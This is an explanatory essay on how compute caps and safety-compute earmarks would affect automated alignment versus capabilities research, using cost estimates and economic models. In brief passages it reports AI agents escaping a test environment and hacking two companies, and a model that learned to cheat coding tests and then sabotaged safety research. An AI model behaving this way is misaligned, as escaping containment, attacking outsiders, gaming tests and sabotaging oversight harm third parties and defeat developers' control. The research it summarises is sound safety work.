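# Compute caps, automated alignment research and compute set aside for safety

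## What is being capped, and what AI-run alignment research is

A compute cap limits how much computing power (*compute*) a company may use for a stated kind of work. Several proposals include caps meant to slow AI development, since companies need large amounts of compute to train new AI systems and test the ideas behind them. Research on making these systems safe uses the same chips, and AI systems now do part of that research. Would a limit on a company's research compute slow its safety work as much as its capabilities work?

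Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, such as improving algorithms, data and training. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Safety research includes alignment research and other work to reduce harm from AI, such as evaluating systems for dangerous abilities and developing methods to monitor systems in use. The effect of a compute cap depends largely on which of these kinds of research it covers and how far alignment research has come to rely on chips rather than people.

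### Why caps are under discussion

Caps came under wide discussion in the summer of 2026, largely because AI systems had taken over much of the work of AI research. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that doing so was not inevitable. People at the company still choose the problems and judge which results to trust. Running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, so chips are one of the few inputs a regulator can still ration.

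On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. The statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in *Import AI 467*, warns that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

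They asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi says this distinction brought in people who think a slowdown is premature. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. A week before the statement came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

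In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted that the letter's signers had given no specific justification for its claims. IFP found mixed evidence on whether automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarks showed capabilities growing faster than before, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up. Under IFP's own version of pacing, companies would move compute and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers or making further automation safer. This assumes that a rule can slow one kind of research without slowing another.

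A compute cap is one candidate. Another is a waiting period, a required delay between finishing a new model and using it to improve later models. It restricts which models may do the research but does not limit the amount of compute.

### Where a company's compute goes

A company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, has two broad uses for compute. It uses some to run finished models (inference) to answer customers' requests. The rest, its research compute, goes to research and development.

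A company uses its research compute for experiments, internal inference, and the large training runs that produce the models it releases. In experiments, researchers run trial trainings and tests to find out what works before they commit to a large run. Internal inference means running finished models for the company's own purposes, which now include research.

Large training runs get most of the public attention but use a small share of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares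 of spending. Final runs' share of the calculations would be somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than large runs do. Three companies are a small sample, but at all three, a rule that restricted only the large training runs would have left most research compute untouched.

The share of compute that goes to research varies by company and year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and half to serve customers, with a larger share going to research in 2024. The economist Li Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show at least 73% of compute spending going to something other than serving paying customers. None of these estimates separates internal inference from experiments, or safety research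 from capabilities research.

Chips can move between uses to some degree. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it can shift between customers, internal use and model research and development. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, so the pool may be less flexible than this suggests. Still, a limit on one use will usually free chips for the others, so the effect of a cap depends heavily on how those chips are then used.

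A human researcher uses compute mainly to run experiments. An AI researcher also uses it for inference when reading earlier results, choosing an idea and writing the code. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel to correct one fault in a small language model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent reads a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, writes it up before seeing any result, and submits its code to a monitoring model for approval. The method then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and a separate evaluator scores the outcome before the agent starts again. Each agent's inference costs about $4 an hour, not including the training.

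A cap on all research compute would therefore limit both how many agents could run at once and how many of their ideas could be tested.

### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do most of the work, including choosing and running the experiments. In 2022, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed an early version of the idea, which was to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align stronger systems, so that people would not have to solve every alignment problem themselves.

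OpenAI took up the plan in July 2023 with a new "superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which Leike discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team gave itself four years to build an AI that could be trusted to do alignment research at about human level, and to solve the rest of the alignment problem with its help. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

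In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a great deal may depend on whether alignment research can be automated safely. He defines an alignment MVP as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He worries about a feedback loop in capabilities research. Once AI systems can do that research well, a company can have plenty of fast, skilled labour for it. Human alignment researchers are slow and scarce by comparison, so safety work that still depends on them will probably run out of time unless someone holds capabilities back for long enough. Carlsmith favours holding capabilities back but doubts that anyone will manage a long global pause, and he thinks safe automation is especially important if the delay is short.

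Carlsmith also argues that if people could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, they could also build an aligned expert-level system (the alignment MVP), which is no harder. They could then use its help with the rest of the work. Anyone who thinks the unaided route can work should therefore think the assisted one can too, and the assisted route might succeed even if the unaided one fails. Carlsmith thinks the alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, though he grants that this is disputable and that both routes might fail.

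People are still involved in the research when there is an alignment MVP. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking the research. Short of hand-off, the agents could keep working while people read the results and step in only when they find a problem. This arrangement may limit how much faster the research goes. If reviewers must read everything before anyone can rely on it, human time becomes the limit again, and extra chips only add to the work waiting for review. Carlsmith acknowledges that evaluation is difficult and is most hopeful about research that gives clear experimental feedback. He lists too little time and too little compute among the ways to fail even with an alignment MVP.

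Experiments in 2026 support the hope for automated alignment research on problems where progress can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify human researchers as the current bottleneck and describe an agent that "turns compute into alignment progress". They tested it on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means no gain over the weak teacher, and 1 means a result as good as training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97, using 800 agent-hours over five days. This cost about $18,000, which according to Anthropic covered both the agents' inference and the model training.

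When the team tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues later found that their agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the agents could revise an idea many times after seeing how it scored, which the researchers could not do. In both studies, people chose the problem and the measure of success.

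Even so, compute already replaces some researchers' time on problems of this kind, which exposes safety research to a cap. A team that had replaced people with agents would notice a cap that would hardly affect a team of people with modest computing needs.

### Four rules, one company

An imaginary company uses 70 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities research, 5 for safety research and 25 for customers. Research therefore gets 75% of its compute, close to the 73% in the accounts that Gan cites. The capabilities compute divides into 7 units for large training runs, 42 for experiments and 21 for internal inference. The safety compute divides into 3 units for experiments and 2 for internal inference. The figure for large training runs roughly follows Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, and the other splits are invented.

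People use "compute cap" loosely for at least four different rules. The table gives one way in which the company could comply with each.

| Rule | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| At most 30 units for all research | 28 | 2 | 70 |
| At most 30 units for experiments | 70 (experiments fall from 42 to 28) | 5 (experiments fall from 3 to 2) | 25 |
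| At most 30 units for capabilities research | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| At least 20 units for safety research | 70 | 20 | 10 |

*A cap on all research compute* takes 45 units out of research. If managers cut everything in proportion, capabilities and safety research each lose 60%. The rule doesn't require this, so managers could instead keep all 5 safety units and leave 25 for capabilities, or abandon safety research and keep 30 for capabilities. A minimum share for customers amounts to the same rule, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 70% as an example. Gan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the time gained from slower development to go to safety research. Under this rule, the company decides whether safety research has the compute to use that time.

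*A cap on experiment compute alone* removes a third of the experiments on each side. In the table, the 15 units it frees go to internal inference, so total research compute stays at 75 and the company's AI researchers do more thinking about fewer experiments. The company could instead use those units for bigger training runs or sell them to customers.

*A cap on capabilities research alone* has the same effect as exempting safety research from a broader cap. The company has 40 units to use elsewhere. It could give all of them to customers, as in the table, or all to safety research, which would then have 45. The rule allows safety research to grow but doesn't require it, and it gives the company a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work.

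*A minimum share for safety research* is a compute earmark, an amount or share that the company must reserve for safety research. In this example, safety research needs 15 more units. Capabilities research keeps its 70 units and its speed if the 15 come from compute that serves customers, but drops to 55 and slows if they come from its own allocation. An earmark alone protects safety research but may not slow capabilities research, so some proposals combine it with a cap.

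To enforce any of the four rules, a regulator would need a verified compute allocation disclosure, in which the company regularly reports what it used its compute for and an outside auditor checks the report. For a cap on all research, the auditor only has to distinguish compute used to serve paying customers from all other compute. A cap on experiments requires the auditor to examine how the research compute was used, and the last two rules require someone to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

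Each limit can also be either a fixed amount, such as a number of chip-hours, or a share of the company's total compute. The difference is large because compute has been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the imaginary company grew at that rate, a 30% cap on research would allow it 120 units after a year, more than the 75 it used before the cap. A fixed limit of 30 units would by then hold research to 7.5% of the company's compute.

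## How a compute cap acts on alignment and capabilities research

A company that loses 60% of its research chips may lose less than 60% of its research, because its researchers can choose experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. How much a cap slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace the missing experiments, and this may differ between alignment and capabilities research.

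### A model of research output

Economists who write about AI research often describe it with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any quantities of the inputs. A common one has two inputs:

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the rate of research progress, L is research labour (the reading, thinking and coding that people or AI systems do), and E is experiment compute. All three are relative to their levels before the cap, so they start at 1. The weight a, which lies between 0 and 1, gives the importance of labour. At the starting point, 1% more labour raises Y by about a%, and 1% more experiment compute raises it by about (1 − a)%.

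The remaining symbol, ρ, determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per worker.

When σ is above 1, labour and experiments are substitutes. A researcher who reads earlier results closely enough to skip a redundant training run has replaced compute with labour, and if such replacements are always available, labour alone can keep raising output. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra labour helps less and less, and output approaches a ceiling that only more experiments can raise. At σ = 0, the scarcer input determines output, as with lorries and drivers. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a · E^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas case.

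Take σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and suppose that labour has a weight of 0.3 in capabilities research and 0.7 in alignment research. These weights are invented. They express the assumption that capabilities research relies more on trial trainings and alignment research more on thinking. Now a rule halves experiment compute and leaves labour as it was:

- Capabilities: Y = 1 / (0.3/1 + 0.7/0.5) = 1/1.7, or about 59% of the former rate.
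- Alignment: Y = 1 / (0.7/1 + 0.3/0.5) = 1/1.3, or about 77%.

Both kinds of research slow down, but capabilities research slows more. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ and for a much deeper cut.

| σ | Capabilities, experiments halved | Alignment, experiments halved | Capabilities, experiments cut by 90% | Alignment, experiments cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
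| 0.5 | 59% | 77% | 14% | 27% |
| 1 | 62% | 81% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 83% | 27% | 63% |

If a cap halves the number of experiments, any value of σ between 0.5 and 2 gives much the same result, and the weights account for most of the difference between alignment and capabilities research. σ matters a great deal if the cap cuts experiments by 90%. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, the weights make no difference and alignment research loses its advantage.

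If σ is 0.5 and experiments are halved, 75% more labour would return alignment research to its former rate, but no amount of extra labour would raise capabilities research above 71% of its former rate. A cap on experiments would therefore restrain capabilities research even in a company with an almost unlimited supply of AI researchers, provided that σ is this low and the weights are roughly right.

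### When AI systems supply the labour

The example held labour fixed, which is reasonable for a team of people. AI researchers run on chips, so a cap on all research compute reduces L as well as E. If AI systems do all the work and the company halves every use of research compute, both inputs fall by half, and so does the output of both alignment and capabilities research. This holds for any σ and any weights because the formula has constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying both inputs by a number multiplies output by the same number. In the imaginary company of the previous section, a 30-unit cap with proportional cuts would leave each kind of research at 40% of its original output.

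A general cap therefore slows alignment and capabilities research by the same proportion if research is fully automated, returns are constant and cuts are proportional. Anyone who expects a cap to favour one kind of research has to say which of these conditions fails.

Human labour is the most obvious exception. Suppose people still do half of the labour in alignment research, AI agents do the other half, and either can do the other's work. Halving all research compute then removes half the experiments but only a quarter of the labour. At σ = 0.5, alignment research keeps 65% of its former rate, while fully automated capabilities research keeps 50%. Alignment research would have kept 77% if people did all of its labour, so the same cap slows it more as it becomes more automated. This is not a reason to avoid automating it, since a fast programme cut to half its rate can still make more progress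 than a slow one at its full rate.

Researchers disagree about how much alignment research will come to depend on chips. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues against the assumption that the capability of AI systems is the bottleneck in alignment research and that the research will therefore speed up as they improve. If other obstacles matter more, a cap would slow alignment research less than the formula suggests, and giving it more chips would help it less.

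A cap also affects the two kinds of research unequally if they have different returns to scale. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute reduces the pace to 71% of its original level. For safety research, Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half also follows a square root. Halving safety compute then leaves 85% of the learning, and removing it leaves 50%. A general cap favours safety research in this model only because of these assumptions, which Gan did not estimate from data. If half of safety learning did not need dedicated compute, a cap would threaten it much less than the fully automated case implies.

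In Gan's set-up, safety learning depends on the share of the company's compute that goes to safety, while the pace of capabilities research depends on the amount of compute. A company that held its safety chips constant while its total compute grew would therefore learn less and less from them. This seems implausible, because a fixed set of experiments should give the same results whatever else the company owns. The assumption would make caps in chip-hours look worse for safety research than caps in shares.

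Running many agents at once creates a further difference in returns. Twice as many agents rarely do twice as much useful work, since they duplicate one another's ideas. A cap reduces the number of agents but need not make each one slower or less able. If effective labour rises with the square root of the number of agents, halving all research compute leaves 71% of the labour and half of the experiments. With the weights and σ of the first example, alignment research then keeps 63% of its rate and capabilities research keeps 55%. The gap is smaller than under a cap on experiments, but it exists even with no human labour.

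Under a cap on experiments alone, the company can use the freed chips to run more AI researchers. Suppose each programme had divided its compute in the most productive way, which with these weights means 30 units for inference and 70 for experiments in capabilities research, and 70 for inference and 30 for experiments in alignment research. If the cap halves experiments and the company moves the freed chips to inference, capabilities research falls to 65% and alignment research to 85%, compared with 59% and 77% in the example with fixed labour. The cap still favours alignment, but it slows capabilities research less than a regulator who counted only the lost experiments would expect.

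AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period of perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before companies can use it for AI research and development. Older models are weaker researchers, so the rule would lower effective labour without changing experiment compute. If it halved effective labour in both programmes, the result of the first example would reverse, with capabilities research keeping 77% of its rate and alignment research 59%. The group would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if it made the rule too complex or too easy to game. On these weights, the exemption matters more for a waiting period than for a cap on experiments.

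### Why a company may cut safety research first

All of these figures assume that managers cut both programmes by the same proportion. A company would do this if it valued both kinds of research and the output of each rose with the square root of its compute, because it would then divide any research budget in the same ratio.

A cap on all research compute gives a company more incentive to cut safety research. Before the cap, a company that wanted more compute for capabilities research could use chips that were serving customers. Once the cap binds, the extra compute can only come from safety research. In the imaginary company, dropping safety research before the cap would have raised capabilities compute from 70 units to 75, a gain of 7%. Under the 30-unit cap, a company that protects its 5 safety units has 25 left for capabilities, and dropping safety research would raise that to 30, a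 gain of 20%. The percentage gain is almost three times as large under the cap, and a tighter cap would increase it further.

Managers may also decide first how much capabilities research they need to keep up with a rival, and give safety research the remaining compute. If they give capabilities research 29 of the 30 units, it loses 59% of its compute and safety research loses 80%.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to cut safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. Much of the harm from AI also falls on people outside the company, so a company that cuts safety research saves the full cost but bears only part of the added risk.

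Gan models the incentive with illustrative numbers. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The first to arrive has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three. Gan fits the model so that each company puts half of its compute into capabilities research. At that pace, slowing down enough to arrive a month later would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by 0.083. Impatience and each company's disregard for the risk it imposes on others would explain passing up a reduction of at most 0.0075, so competition for the prize must explain the rest. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

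Safety research stays at a fixed share of compute in that model, so it explains why companies want more capabilities compute but not whether they would take it from safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each company buys compute and chooses how to divide it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The formula for safety is s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), where X is the compute spent on safety, p is the performance of the system and A is a constant. The exponent α describes how well safety responds to compute, and θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A separate exponent, β, describes how well performance responds to compute.

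For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. When compute is scarce, companies buy less safety, but they also build less capable systems, which need less of it. If safety and performance both rise with the square root of compute, the threshold is θ = 1, and halving both kinds of spending would lower the safety index by about 16% at θ = 0.5 and raise it by about 19% at θ = 1.5. They checked the result by solving the model numerically at many points and did not prove it in general. A price rise also differs from a cap, since a company can still buy more compute at the higher price. But the result shows that a company that cuts its safety spending when compute is scarce may end up with a safer or a less safe system, depending on θ, which nobody has measured well.

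If a rule affects companies unequally, the outcome is harder to predict. In the same model, a moderate discount on compute for one company can make a disaster more likely, but a discount large enough to put its rivals out of contention makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured company can then spend on safety without losing to them. This assumes the prize is the same however capable the winning system is.

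The temptation to cut safety research is also limited. If the same 30-unit cap binds every company, a rival that abandons safety research gets 20% more capabilities compute than one that protects its 5 units. Under Gan's square-root assumption, the rival's capabilities research would be about 10% faster. Some managers would accept falling behind by that much to protect safety research, particularly if customers or staff cared about safety, and others would not. No government has yet imposed such a cap, so the argument that companies would cut safety first is based on their incentives, not on observed behavior.

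Some designs avoid relying on the company's choice. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping only capabilities research, including the internal inference used for it. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the takeoff of automated AI research by a year. Under such a rule, a company gains no capabilities compute by abandoning safety research, unless it can pass off capabilities research as safety research.

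### How well labour can replace experiments

If returns are constant, σ doesn't change the effect of a general cap on fully automated research. It matters for a cap on experiments, and for teams where people still do part of the work. Researchers have discussed the value of σ mostly in a debate over whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics expect this process to stall for lack of experiments.

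Epoch AI made that objection using an estimate from US manufacturing, where economists have put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar and labour had a weight of one half, unlimited labour with fixed compute could speed up progress at most about sixfold.

Tom Davidson argues against the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He calculates that the maximum speed-up is 2 at ρ = −1, 32 at −0.2 and about 1,000 at −0.1, with no limit at ρ = 0. A maximum below 10 seems implausible to him, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a company with unlimited and extremely able researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. He concludes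 that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1.

This argument rests on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. His other reasons concern the use of manufacturing data. Estimates from those data describe what happens when a firm adds workers, whereas automated researchers may also become cleverer and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising a whole staff from the level of its median member to that of its best would speed up progress sixfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ, because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. By the same logic, a cap would slow research most soon after it took effect, and less once researchers had learned to work with fewer experiments. Davidson thinks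 automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

He also objects to stretching the formula far beyond the data. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This objection is weaker for a moderate cap, since halving experiments also changes the ratio by a factor of two. With σ in Davidson's preferred range, the first example would give about 61% for capabilities research and 81% for alignment research, close to the 59% and 77% at σ = 0.5.

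Davidson's point that researchers need chips only to run experiments matters more for the design of a cap. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A cap in chip-hours therefore loosens over time unless the regulator tightens it. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years, without a matching slowdown in algorithmic progress.

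In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the matter with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Following the definition of σ, they looked at how much the companies increased research compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58 when they measured research compute in the ordinary way, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper, and the companies had bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by the compute in a company's large training runs. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the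 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which points to near-perfect complements. Experiments had become more expensive on this measure because training runs had grown so fast, and the companies had kept paying for them.

The two estimates still differed widely in further checks. They were 2.30 and −0.01 with data from DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 and −0.77 with data from 2020 onwards. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but a different calculation of compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and so indicates complements.

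The data on research compute, which matter most, are weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report on the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that the same ratio of one to three held at every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs amounted to under a tenth of its research spending, which suggests a very different ratio. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu say the near-frontier estimate in particular could be "badly wrong", because their assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and they treat all labour as equally skilled.

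If σ is about 2.6, a company can make up for lost experiments with more AI researchers, so a cap on experiments alone would slow its research only moderately. If σ is near zero and research depends on near-frontier experiments, the same cap would slow research almost in proportion, and extra researchers wouldn't help. In this second case, a company that halved its compute for both experiments and its largest training runs could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because its frontier models would be smaller. With human researchers, it would keep improving its algorithms at the old rate while training smaller models.

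The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of how AI labour replaces human labour in AI research, cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute may hold back progress. It leaves the question of how compute is divided among its uses to future research.

All of this evidence concerns capabilities research. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for alignment research, and making one would require years of figures on alignment teams' staff and compute, which companies do not release. Jensen and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They assumed that both follow the same kind of curve, citing results on a few safety benchmarks.

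The experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest that σ may vary a good deal within the field. Experiments on a model as small as the one Chen and colleagues' agents worked with need so little compute that labour is the main constraint. But however much labour researchers have, they cannot learn from small experiments alone whether a method will still work at production scale, as Wen and colleagues' trial showed.

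## How much compute alignment research uses

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). These estimates appear to be the only direct measurement that a frontier company has published. Anthropic released them on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after Amodei had called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore matter in a later effort to pace AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

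### What the 6% and 12% cover

Both percentages are shares of the same compute, but the 6% depends on the purpose of the work and the 12% on who led it, so a safety experiment that AI agents designed and ran could count towards both. The two figures aren't enough to calculate the overlap, but automated safety research can't have used more than 6% of Anthropic's research compute that week. If agents led the same share of safety research as of other research, it used about 0.7%.

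The company's models write more than 80% of its code, but code that Claude writes for a person's experiment presumably doesn't count toward the 12%. Wheatley says the concern behind the measurement is a shift from AI collaborating with people to AI leading, for example by choosing the direction of research. Writing code also takes little compute compared with running the experiment.

One week is a short period to measure because large training runs start and stop. If a run using a tenth of research compute ends and its chips sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 6.7%, even though safety research gets no more compute. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor these measurements themselves.

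The 6% also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. In their illustration, research with little effect on capabilities gets just under 6% of all research compute before the cap. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but if Anthropic counted work that improves both as safety research, its share would be lower under Larsen and Dean's stricter definition.

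Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If all the rest went to research and development, safety research had about 4% of the company's total. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip; the low end of its 90% range is 842,000. Four per cent of the central estimate is about 48,000 H100s, or 8 million H100-hours a week. This is a rough figure, and the true number in July was probably higher because Anthropic's compute spending had been doubling about every six months.

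No other frontier company appears to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's 20% pledge in 2023 was a promise about future use. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to estimate safety's share of each company's research from public material, but a commenter objected that companies publish little of their work on frontier language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research, so the estimate may understate safety's share of its work. Even a complete count of papers would be a poor guide to compute, because a paper can result from either a proof or a month of training.

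### Costs by kind of work

Alignment projects range from work that needs no experiments to work that needs a new model trained from scratch. The H100-hours in this comparison are based on each chip running at 40% of its peak speed, and the dollar figures are based on a rental price of $2.50 an hour.

Theoretical alignment research uses little compute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras study a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without needing far more computation than its opponent. The proof required no training runs. AI systems doing such work would need compute for inference, but a cap on compute for experiments would barely affect them.

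Researchers also train small models to misbehave so that they can study the fault and test fixes. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They reproduced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Earlier work had used a model with 32 billion. Training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a modest set of examples takes one chip and costs a few dollars.

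More realistic versions use more compute and need access to a company's own systems. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat on the tests, and then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. An outside team could not have run the same experiment without those tasks, even with plenty of chips.

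Work on supervising stronger models can also take little compute if small models stand in for large ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the strong model had 4 billion parameters and its weak teacher had 0.5 billion, according to Anthropic. The agents' entire search for better methods cost about $18,000, enough to rent an H100 for 7,200 hours.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, takes a lot of compute to cover large models thoroughly. A common method is to run a model on a great deal of text, store its internal activity and train additional networks to break that activity into recognisable concepts. Researchers may need separate networks for every layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a 2024 set of such networks for models of up to 27 billion parameters, took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.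 That comes to at least 44,000 H100-hours, or about $110,000. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), covers the whole Gemma 3 family and required storing about 110 petabytes of data, compared with roughly 20 for the original.

Changes to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, take the most compute to study because each test may require training a new model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AI behaves well cut a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used models of the same size to test whether removing text about biological threats from the training data would keep a model ignorant of them.

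By a standard approximation, training such a model takes six calculations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 550 billion tokens, so one model took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. This is roughly 16,000 H100-hours, or $40,000, and the project needed several models. Filtering the text added less than 1% to the training compute. Once someone has shown that a safety method of this kind works, using it therefore takes little extra compute, and nearly all the compute goes into training the models for the comparison.

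The compute this takes grows quickly with scale. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 14 million H100-hours. The 48,000 chips in the estimate for Anthropic would need twelve days to repeat that run, and twenty-four to train one model with a change and one without. If the models used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, each would occupy all of those chips for ten months. A company can save some compute by trying a safety change in a run it had already planned, but then it has no second model to compare the result with.

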